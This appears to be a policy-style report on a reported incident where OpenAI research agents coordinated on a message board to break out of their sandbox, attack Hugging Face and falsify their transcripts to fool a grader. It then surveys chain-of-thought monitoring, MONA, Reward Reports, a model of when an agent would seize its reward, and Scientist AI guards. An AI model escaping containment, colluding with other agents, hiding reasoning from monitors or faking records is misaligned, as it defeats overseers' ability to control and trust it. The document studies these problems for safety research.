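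It is hard to say what a hundredfold drop would have meant in July, because the agents recruited each other. With far fewer agents inclined to misbehave, the message board might never have started, or one agent's discovery might still have drawn in many others. If the agents had acted independently, 700 attackers would have become about seven.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board.

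METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, whereas OpenAI treats the search for solutions online as a primary driver. METR and Redwood had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the grader, 89 in solutions or earlier attempts at the tasks, and 21 in helping other agents. When limited to one main motive per agent, it selected the grader for about 60 and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail. The disagreement with OpenAI is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI also says that most agents already had the right flag and were trying to satisfy the grader.

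The degree of cooperation is harder to explain. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, so that the others could learn about the grader. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% joined in. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

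At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent successfully tested this by making the record differ from what it had actually run. The agents said they aimed to fool the automated grader, and they rarely wrote about hiding from people.

The investigation didn't cover training, so it can't confirm OpenAI's explanation of how these habits arose. It also didn't assess the effectiveness of the safeguards or OpenAI's own response. OpenAI chose the date range, and nearly all the material came from 7 July or later. The investigators couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material, and noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

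OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the text indicates any important removals. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI's technical report calls the attack a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test, which implies that the agents pursued an assigned task too literally and ignored everything else. This fits their persistence, but they had been instructed to use only the specified flaw. An agent that followed that instruction literally would have given up when the flaw didn't yield a solution. Faking evidence of a proper solution also doesn't accomplish the task under any interpretation.

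The model's behavior makes sense if it had learned to satisfy whatever scores it. Højmark and colleagues found signs of this tendency in an older OpenAI model. Willison (2026) gave an early version of this explanation a day after OpenAI's disclosure, writing that the model had broken out to steal the answers. The transcripts suggest something odder, that the agents had the answers and wanted to make them look legitimate.

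A wish for a high score does not easily explain why some agents sacrificed their own chances. Many of them believed their score was already lost, because the grader would see that they had found the flag improperly, so they had little to lose by helping others. But at least one that still had a large budget hesitated, then gave in when other agents pressed it. Training in collaboration may explain this better.

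Others regard the incident as an ordinary security failure. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, by a specialist in Linux and container security, concludes that "everything that can be exploited will be exploited". OpenAI had given many agents the same login to a shared service with a route to the internet. It also failed to act on several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. A better sandbox would probably have prevented the attack, but the holes in the sandbox don't explain why the agents tried to get out. The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests, as OODA Loop's *What Happened* argues forcefully. The first agents to misuse the package service were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein database.

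These explanations don't exclude each other. The evidence fits best with a model that had learned to satisfy graders and to work with other agents, in a sandbox too weak to contain it. Further experiments could test this:

- Tell some agents that the grader checks only the flag, and others that it also reads the transcript. If the agents serve the grader, the first group should submit the flag and stop while the second looks for ways to fake a solution. If they care about the task itself, the wording of the instructions should matter more than beliefs about the grader.
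- Put other models of similar ability in an equally leaky sandbox, with imitation systems in place of real ones. If they break out just as often, the sandbox was the main problem and there was nothing special about the research model.
- Compare versions of the research model from before and after the training that rewarded cheating. If only the later versions attack, that training is probably to blame.

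Only OpenAI could run the last of these, because no one else has the research model. Outsiders could try the first with GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model made up only about 5% of the agents in the attack.

### The pause and the new rules

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs soon after the alert, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. At that point, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller training runs and tests.

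The attack on Hugging Face was one reason OpenAI paused training. Another was early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI says that Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, although a different model from the same family was involved in the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July.

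OpenAI is also changing what it rewards. More of its graders now assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and reward it for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses the lack of a good way to stop, but it's difficult to get right. An honest agent with a 10% chance of earning a reward of 1 for solving a hard task would learn to give up if stopping always earned 0.3. The grader should therefore reward stopping only when the task is broken, but developers often don't know whether it is, as with the 198 unsolved tasks. They could mix in tasks they broke on purpose, although a model might learn to recognise those. OpenAI is also building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their permissions over long periods.

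OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the rule covers every use with tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it had already studied the incident closely, so an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test. The rule about pausing may be the more important change, because the run continued even after responders had linked the message board to an ExploitGym run on 27 June.

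The two-week pause seems to have ended by 18 August, but a second followed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced that frontier training was resuming with stronger containment, including offline environments. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that the restart covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models. It isn't clear whether the large run held back in August has started.

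OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays" but gives no total. Experts who spoke to Forlini put the computing cost of the investigation at $4 million to $15 million. Their estimate excludes staff time and postponed research, which may well have cost more. Monitoring is a continuing expense. It uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers, so a training run that spends $10 million on generating attempts would need about $2 million more for monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra's release was also delayed, but OpenAI attributed that delay to the model's hacking ability.

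## Rules on which reward signals may be used in training

Investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face in detail because the agents had written down what they were doing and why. Whether future agents will be as open depends partly on how developers reward them in training. One proposed rule would bar developers from rewarding or penalizing an agent's chain of thought, so that it remains informative. Another would limit how far into the future an action's results can count toward its reward, and a third would require developers to document what they reward.

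### Keeping reasoning text out of the reward

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, gives two reasons why reasoning text can reveal a model's intentions. First, models need the text for hard tasks. Today's language models can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work between one word and the next, so a long series of steps has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Second, models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. This tendency is less dependable, because a model could lose it and still do the task.

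Ordinary rewards give a model no direct reason to disguise its reasoning. In the bug-fixing example, the tests score only the repaired code, so a model that plans to delete a failing test gets no extra reward for leaving that plan out of its reasoning.

That changes if a monitor reads the reasoning and the developer subtracts reward for what it finds. Suppose the monitor catches every written plan to cheat and the reward is cancelled. At the earlier pass rates of 30% for honest work and 90% for cheating, honest work then earns 0.3 on average and cheating openly earns 0, but cheating without writing down the plan still earns 0.9. If the model ever tried this, training would favour it.

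According to a short summary in the essay *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI ran a test in 2025 in which they rewarded models for hacking but penalised explicit reasoning about it, and the models learned to hack in ways that the monitors missed. A developer in that position still has a model that cheats, but has lost a good way of detecting it. The loss could be large, because in tests by OpenAI, monitors that saw only a model's actions and final answers did far worse than monitors that read its reasoning.

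Leaving the reasoning text unscored doesn't protect it completely. Korbak and colleagues note that the same weights may produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to look good can affect the reasoning too. Human raters who see the reasoning may also let it influence their ratings, though a developer can easily hide it from them. And if a developer uses a monitor to find and fix flawed training tasks, several training runs may leave it with models whose cheating the monitor doesn't catch. This risk is harder to avoid, because a developer could hardly ignore a flaw that its monitor had found.

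The rule's main drawback is that a developer can't correct bad reasoning directly. For example, OpenAI's new graders, which assess how an agent completed a task, would have to use its actions rather than its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues find it plausible, though far from clear, that scoring the reasoning could make models considerably safer, and they don't want developers to preserve monitorability regardless of the drawbacks.

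*Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) trained models specifically to make their reasoning easier to monitor. Monitorability improved, even in models where it had already deteriorated. The paper does not establish how well the gains survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring. If they do last, a ban on every reward based on reasoning text would be too broad. A narrower rule might forbid penalties for admitting a bad intention but allow rewards for being informative. That rule would be harder to enforce, because someone would have to judge what each reward encourages, whereas under a complete ban an engineer only has to check whether the grader received the text.

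OpenAI and Anthropic both say they follow some version of the rule. Korbak, Carroll and Baker, writing for OpenAI in March 2026, describe an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) states that the company doesn't train against monitoring of the chain of thought, with two exceptions: a technical error, and the use of filters with access to the reasoning to help select some transcripts of earlier models as training examples. As of late 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said whether they followed such a rule. DeepSeek's published recipe for its R1 model breaks a strict version of the rule by rewarding the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, although this doesn't penalise the model for admitting anything.

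### How developers broke the rule by accident

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had been reading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. It found this after building a system that detects such cases automatically and using it to check past training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had used the affected grader in 1.5% of training attempts.

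OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (CoT is short for chain of thought) describes the evidence. Giving the graders access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the scores they gave. The models' results on the monitorability test from Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the monitorability results, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also trained models with various amounts of pressure on the reasoning. All but one of these experiments involved more affected attempts than any of the released models, and the pressure wasn't enough to change the properties OpenAI measured.

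Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would have caused. It still had doubts about effects too small for the tests to detect. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differ slightly, so OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning. Redwood guessed that the training run may have produced ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A 1% effect on 1.5% of them would still cover 1.5 billion tokens, plausibly more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on how quickly reasoning text deteriorates.

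The monitorability test could also miss a narrow change. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of the attempts that the affected grader scored, and the grader gave those attempts lower scores. Such remarks would appear in about one attempt in 67,000 across the whole run, but the model might learn to leave them out without otherwise changing its reasoning. Redwood puts the chance that training suppressed remarks of this general kind at perhaps 3%. It thinks the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action if the model tried one, but people could miss an early sign that the model had bad goals.

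Anthropic had disclosed a larger error a month earlier. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, the code that computed the reward had access to the chain of thought. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

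Anthropic doesn't know how much this error changed the models' reasoning, but thinks it may have made Mythos Preview somewhat better at keeping secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a secret side task without giving itself away. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. This isn't strong evidence that the error caused harm, because Mythos Preview was far more capable than its predecessors, and Opus 4.6 had been trained with the same error.

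Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier cases of training against the chain of thought. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear internally about whether it wanted to avoid the practice at all.

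Redwood suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the graders receive. If 8% of samples contain reasoning text, the chance of finding at least one is over 99.9%. That chance falls to about 78% if 1.5% of samples contain it, and to about 1% if 0.01% do. For rarer errors, a developer can take a stored attempt, change only the reasoning text and score it again. If the score changes by more than its normal variation, the reasoning is affecting the reward. A program can repeat this test on a very large number of attempts. Redwood guesses that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up, a very small effort for a company that trains frontier models.

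In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI's disclosure then showed that this praise was partly mistaken, which OpenAI itself hadn't known until it ran the scan. Redwood follows the subject closely, so its mistake suggests that outsiders can't tell from published information whether a company is keeping to the rule.

Redwood also warns against concentrating too much on accidental scoring. Developers train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, so a habit of leaving things out of their reasoning can pass from one generation to the next. Anthropic says that some earlier models in Mythos Preview's lineage did have an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Developers therefore need to measure monitorability as well as check what the graders see. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing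 Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test datasets and the code for computing the monitorability score, which should help other developers measure it.

### Rewarding each step on its prospects

A monitor helps only if it detects the cheat. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to avoid teaching some cheats even when no one can spot them. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), targets reward hacks in which an early step sets up a later one and neither would be enough alone.

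In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of an attempt also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it. MONA removes this connection by setting the discount factor γ to 0, so that training adjusts each step only according to that step's own score:

score of a step = rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects. The overseer, a person or another model, must make this estimate without seeing what happened next. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but training encourages only plans whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer.

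Farquhar and colleagues tried this on a small Gemini model that wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. The code's score depended mainly on how many of the ten tests it passed.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can encourage an agent to cheat by writing easy tests for its own code. Suppose that thorough tests and trivial tests both score 1, and that the agent's code passes 60% of the thorough tests but all the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the scores for writing and passing the tests, so it favours trivial tests, which earn a total of 2, over thorough tests, which earn 1.6. Under MONA, the test-writing step scores 1 either way, so the agent has no incentive to make the tests easy.

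In the experiment, the agent given ordinary training learned to write correct but overly simple tests and code that didn't solve the full problem. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on good tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on those tests, although both agents had received the same kind of feedback. The task had only two steps, and the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism well, but it doesn't show how MONA would perform on a repair that takes hundreds of commands.

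In a second experiment, an agent rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan using only the rewritten text. The experiment was set up so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent, unlike the MONA agent, learned to pass on the nationality through its tone. For instance, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't notice.

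But the hidden signals returned when Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the loan decision from the rewritten text and based approval of the rewriting step on how that decision turned out. The rule therefore has to forbid outcome-based approval as well as long horizons.

The researchers also accidentally ran the experiment with the monitor's penalty reversed, so that the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They think this is because the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The reward for correct decisions was enough to produce hidden signalling without any penalty for open reasoning, at least in this case.

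MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't easily learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it looked like a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have rated it poorly. Silver and Sutton argue for rewarding agents by results on very similar grounds, so a developer can't fully follow both their advice and MONA.

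Step-by-step approval also takes more work. For the coding agent's ten attempts at a bug, at 50 steps each, MONA needs 500 judgements instead of ten test results. A model could make most of these judgements, but the agent might then learn to make bad steps look good to that model. MONA also does not prevent cheats that need only one step, such as writing the expected answers into the code.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise in which actual rewards count for the next M steps and the overseer's approval covers everything after that. In a simple simulated world, agents trained with a larger M tended to perform better but were also more likely to learn the reward hack. A regulator could in principle cap M, much as Osogami would cap the number of steps an agent takes without supervision. An inspector could test compliance by changing the results late in a stored attempt and checking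 that the training scores from more than M steps earlier stay the same. Either cap would first require a definition of a step.

In January 2025, MONA's developers recommended improving monitoring first for the systems of the time, and reserving MONA for far more capable agents or for cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable. That advice still seems reasonable after the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI hadn't yet tried the easier remedy of running its monitors on that test.

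### Documenting the reward

A documentation rule leaves the developer free to choose any reward but requires it to explain the choice. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed documents for this purpose, meant for designers and regulators, alongside existing documentation for datasets and models. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) then developed a template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*.

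The Reward Report template has six sections: basic details of the system, what it optimises and why, whom it affects, its implementation, its evaluation, and the plan for maintaining it. Gilbert and colleagues argue that a description written once, at release, isn't enough, because a system's effects change as people use it and developers retrain it. A Reward Report therefore includes a schedule for reviews, a list of events that trigger an extra review, and a changelog of what the developer changed and why.

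A short report for the coding agent might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What does training optimise? | Repairs that pass the tests: 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for taking too many steps |
| Over what horizon? | One attempt, without discounting; trouble that the repair causes later doesn't count |
| On whose feedback? | The test suite's; no user or reviewer scores the work |
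| What does the developer watch but not reward? | How often a passing attempt changes the test files; programmers' ratings of a random sample of repairs |
| What are the known failures? | Writing expected answers into the code; altering tests |
| What triggers a revision? | A new reward or penalty; altered tests in more than 1% of passing attempts; any sign that reasoning text affects the score |
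| What has changed? | Date, reason and result of each change to the reward |

The entries on reward, horizon and feedback describe the agent that Golubev and colleagues trained. The measures to watch and the triggers, including the 1% threshold, are suggestions.

Such a report could catch problems like the one Cursor had with clarifying questions. If the company had listed the share of responses containing edits as a measure to watch and set a threshold for it, the decline would have triggered a review automatically. Later staff could then have read in the changelog why the reward function treats questions as it does. For a model that can change every five hours, triggers like this are more practical than a full review of each version.

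Gilbert and colleagues wrote the first examples themselves. Their main one covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve through users' feedback. They worked with its designers and identified questions that the existing documentation did not answer, such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation. They also wrote reports for a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project, and set up a public collection that others could add to. The designers' help with the BlenderBot report was a smaller commitment than a company would make by keeping such a report up to date for its own product.

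Companies do publish some of the same information in other forms, as Cursor did in its technical report. Anthropic's risk update says that during early internal use, Mythos Preview did things such as gaining more access than a task required. The company then added training tasks that penalise such behaviour but give no reward for completion, so that the model would have no incentive to find a more hidden way of doing the same thing. This is roughly what a changelog entry should contain, although Anthropic redacted other parts of the document to protect commercial information. Companies would probably raise the same objection to a requirement to publish full Reward Reports, and could more easily accept one that let them show the sensitive parts only to a regulator.

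A Reward Report is also only as accurate as the developer's knowledge of its own training. Before its scan, OpenAI could have written in good faith, but wrongly, that no grader read GPT-5.4's chain of thought. Under the template, developers are already asked to describe how they measure each part of the reward. For reasoning text, that description should include the result of a direct check like the one Redwood suggests.

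## Proposals to forbid some agents or build AI that is not an agent

Rules on rewards and horizons assume that developers will keep building more capable agents. Some researchers think developers shouldn't build certain agents until someone knows how to make them safe. Some of them also want to build a powerful AI system that isn't an agent.

### The case against long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, proposes a ban on some long-term planning agents. These agents produce plans and favor those they predict will better serve a given goal over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize reward over a long horizon.

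Suppose such an agent plans far better than people do. The people who control its reward may at some point withhold it, perhaps because they dislike what the agent is doing. The agent could prevent this by taking control of the reward and keeping people away from it. If it has the opportunity, this plan yields more reward than continuing to obey. Until then, hiding the plan yields more reward than revealing it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to training a grizzly bear, which performs tricks for fish as a cub but can take the fish from the trainer's hands once it is grown.

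Safety tests are unlikely to reveal such a plan. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, explains that testers may have to give an agent a real chance to escape human control to find out whether it would take it. If the chance is fake, a capable agent may recognise the test and behave well until it is released. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents.

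In a 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy's podcast, Cohen listed the assumptions behind an earlier, more technical version of the argument. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming and testing hypotheses about the world, and it must gather information whenever doing so is worthwhile. It must not rule out in advance that interfering with the source of its reward would bring more reward, and trying this must not lose it much reward. It must also have some way of taking over that it can expect to work. Under these assumptions, Cohen expects a sufficiently advanced agent to seize human infrastructure and probably cause human extinction as a side effect. Even after that, the chance that something would interrupt its reward would never reach zero, so the agent could always gain a little by using more energy to protect itself. Cohen doesn't predict that anyone will build an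 agent that meets all the assumptions.

To enforce the ban, Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and production controls, including stringent controls on the resources needed to build these agents. According to Osogami, they would treat a system as "dangerously capable" if its developer trained it with enough resources that it might have dangerous capabilities. A regulator could then act before the system existed. To cover other countries, Cohen suggests verifiable treaties or restrictions on access to the necessary hardware. As a smaller step, companies could disclose more about their safety tests. Cohen would relax the rules once researchers could show that a long-term planning agent was safe.

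### When seizing the reward pays

A simple model shows how the agent's horizon affects this argument. In each period, an agent that complies earns a reward of 1 with probability q. The rest of the time it fails at its task or people withhold the reward. An agent that tries to seize the reward first spends k periods earning nothing. With probability s it succeeds and earns 1 in every later period, and otherwise it never earns anything again. With discount factor γ, the two plans are worth

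complying: q / (1 − γ)

seizing: sγᵏ / (1 − γ)

Seizing therefore pays when

sγᵏ > q

Suppose q = 0.95 and k = 10. If γ = 0.9, then γ¹⁰ is about 0.35, and seizing isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to work. If γ = 0.999, then γ¹⁰ is about 0.99, and seizing is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 0.96. A seizure that is certain to succeed becomes worthwhile when γ rises above about 0.995.

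The result also depends on how well the agent does by complying:

| Chance of reward from complying (q) | Success chance needed at γ = 0.9 | Success chance needed at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Seizing never pays | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | Seizing never pays | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

An agent with a nearly impossible task has little to lose, so even a short horizon may not deter it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in roughly this position, since no OpenAI model had previously solved the tasks they discussed most. A developer who relies on short horizons for safety should also avoid giving agents tasks they can almost never complete honestly.

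The discount factor applies to each period, whatever its length. At γ = 0.999 and q = 0.95, a seizure that takes more than 51 periods is never worthwhile for the agent. If a period is a working day, that rules out any plan with more than about ten weeks of preparation without reward. If a period is a single computer command, an agent might run through 51 of them in a few minutes.

Most importantly, the model leaves out the possibility that an agent might prepare in secret while still doing the work it is rewarded for. It would then lose no reward by preparing, and seizing the reward would be the better choice whenever s > q, whatever the value of γ. The model also fixes the seized reward at 1 per period, although an agent that controlled the computer might be able to award itself more. On the other hand, people might regain control later, or the agent might overestimate its chances. Finally,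 the model assumes that the agent chooses between plans by comparing future rewards.

### How well the premises hold up

Some evidence suggests that trained models pursue reward, but nearly all of it concerns reward for the task at hand. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, the model Højmark and colleagues studied and the model Anthropic trained on hackable tasks all showed signs of trying to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's model was even willing to tamper with its own reward function. But none of these cases shows an agent giving up reward now to control it permanently later, which is what the argument for a ban requires.

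In the 2024 interview, Cohen said that language models were reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", and that their ability came mainly from imitating human text. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, so his assessment is less reassuring now.

Researchers also disagree about what a capable agent would learn from its rewards. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent that understood its own training could see that every past success had put a high number in some memory location, so writing that number directly would look like a reliable way to succeed at any future task. But the agent may equally have learned to value finishing the tasks, and Byrnes's comparison with people who avoid an addictive drug suggests that it might then refuse the shortcut. Cohen accepts that many people would turn down a machine that gave them any experience they wanted, and says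 that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. He still expects the most capable reinforcement learners to behave differently, because an agent that considers different possibilities for where reward comes from will tend to collect more of it. His expectation is plausible for an agent selected purely for reward across many environments, but much less certain for one first trained on human text.

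The claim about testing is stronger, although it applies mainly to tests that an agent passes. A failed test can be very informative. OpenAI learned a great deal about its research model from a test that went wrong, and Anthropic's simulated exercises showed that one model would attack outside systems. Cohen replies that tricking agents works only until one of them recognizes the trick. Years of good results with less capable agents would then be no evidence of how that agent would behave.

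Making a test more realistic may not stop a model from recognizing it. Researchers at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio co-leads, disturbed the internal activations of language models while the models processed a chosen sentence. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances imitated dropout, a technique that developers have used in training. A model might therefore detect training from signs inside itself, even if the scenario looked completely real. The study doesn't show that any model uses such signs to decide how to behave.

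The threshold is probably the weakest part of the proposal. Osogami points out that training compute is the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues suggest, and that they don't say what amount should be forbidden. In the interview, Cohen mentioned "10 to the 20 something" operations and then "maybe 10 to the 30 something". By Osogami's estimate, Meta took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024. A limit of 10²⁵ would have covered that model, which was far from capable of taking control from humans. A limit of 10³⁰ would allow a training run 25,000 times as large. Either limit would also miss planning ability that comes from computation after training.

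Cohen accepts that a ban would stop some harmless systems, but argues that it would be too dangerous for governments to wait for a precise boundary. He would exempt systems trained only to imitate people. Such a system might need superhuman ability to predict exactly how someone would finish an essay, but the essay would be no better than a person's. The exemption would cover few leading models today, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning.

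Cohen has also designed an agent with a short horizon, called Boxed Myopic AI. It talks to a person in a sealed room, and only the reward from that session counts. When the person presses the button to leave, the session ends before the door opens. The agent might understand how its advice would affect the outside world, but those effects could not change its reward. It could still flatter or deceive the person in the room. It would also be inconvenient for work that needs constant contact with the outside, such as running a company's servers.

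### What Scientist AI would do

Bengio's main alternative is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and would only answer questions with probabilities. The 2025 paper divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the means of acting on the world, and argues that an AI system needs all three to escape human control.

A query consists of a question with its context, X, and a possible answer, Y. For example, X might describe a failing test and its error log, and Y might be "the fault is in the function that reads dates". The system returns its estimate of the probability that Y is true given X. To do so, it generates several theories that could explain its data, D, and weights each theory T by how probable the data make it:

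P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | X, D)

The system multiplies each theory's weight by the answer's probability under that theory, then adds the results for all the theories. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 under a theory with a weight of 0.8, and 0.1 under another with a weight of 0.2, the result is 0.74. Before the system sees any data, it favours simple theories by halving a theory's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. A theory with ten extra bits of hidden instructions would start with about a thousandth of the weight it would have without them. Exact calculation over all possible theories would take far too long, so a neural network would approximate it.

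Scientist AI would learn from human text without learning to imitate it. A language model trained on the sentence "the bug is fixed" learns that people write such things. Scientist AI would instead record that a certain programmer wrote the sentence and treat its truth as a separate unknown. It could then consider both the possibility that the programmer fixed the bug and the possibility that the programmer was too hasty in saying so.

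The predictor's training would also exclude any reward for the effects of its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this consequence invariance in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The system learns only from a fixed set of data, and its developers may not choose between versions based on what happened after people used them. OpenAI's practice of comparing versions of a chatbot in trials with users would break this rule, even if users' ratings were never used in training.

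The 2025 paper proposes using the system to guard ordinary agents. For example, a coding agent might try to delete a folder when a safety rule forbids it to destroy the user's work. The rule has several plausible readings, because "work" may or may not include files that the user's programs generated. The guard estimates the probability that the deletion would violate at least one of these readings, and blocks the action if the probability is above a set limit. Claude Code's auto mode already uses a second model for a similar purpose, but it is an ordinary language model, and Bengio and colleagues worry that such models may be deceptive themselves. They also say that the guard must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. As a first step, they would adapt an existing language model, which they admit would not be perfectly reliable.

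The 2026 version of the guard compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it doesn't. This avoids rejecting an answer because of harm that would have happened anyway, but it can allow large increases in risk while blocking tiny ones. If the limit allowed the odds to triple, an answer that raised the risk of a disaster from 30% to 50% would pass, because the odds would rise by a factor of only 2.3. The guard would block an answer that raised the risk from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, because the odds would rise tenfold. A practical guard would probably also need a limit on the total risk.

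Besides using the system as a guard, Bengio and colleagues suggest it could propose the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories, for people to carry out. This would suit much of science, though people would still have to wait for real results.

### The 2026 safety case

Progress in 2026 has been mainly theoretical. In July, LawZero released a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Here a predictor counts as "dangerous" if, even with the guard in place, its chance of causing a serious harm would be above a set threshold. The main theorem is

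P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors found at any one level of fit to the training objective, among all the predictors that training could start from. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, if a disaster required the guard to approve 40 separate harmful steps, and a random predictor had an even chance of approving each one, about one predictor in a trillion would approve all 40. If training made such predictors a thousand times as common, the bound would still be one in a billion.

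This example treats the errors as independent, which they may not be. One mistaken idea about computer security might lead a predictor to wrongly approve all 40 steps. The theorem allows for this through C, but its conclusion is reassuring only if C is small, which the paper argues but doesn't measure. The strongest reason to expect a small C is that nothing in the training rewards harm. That is a decent reason, but the theorem doesn't rule out harmful errors that arise as a side effect of something the training favours.

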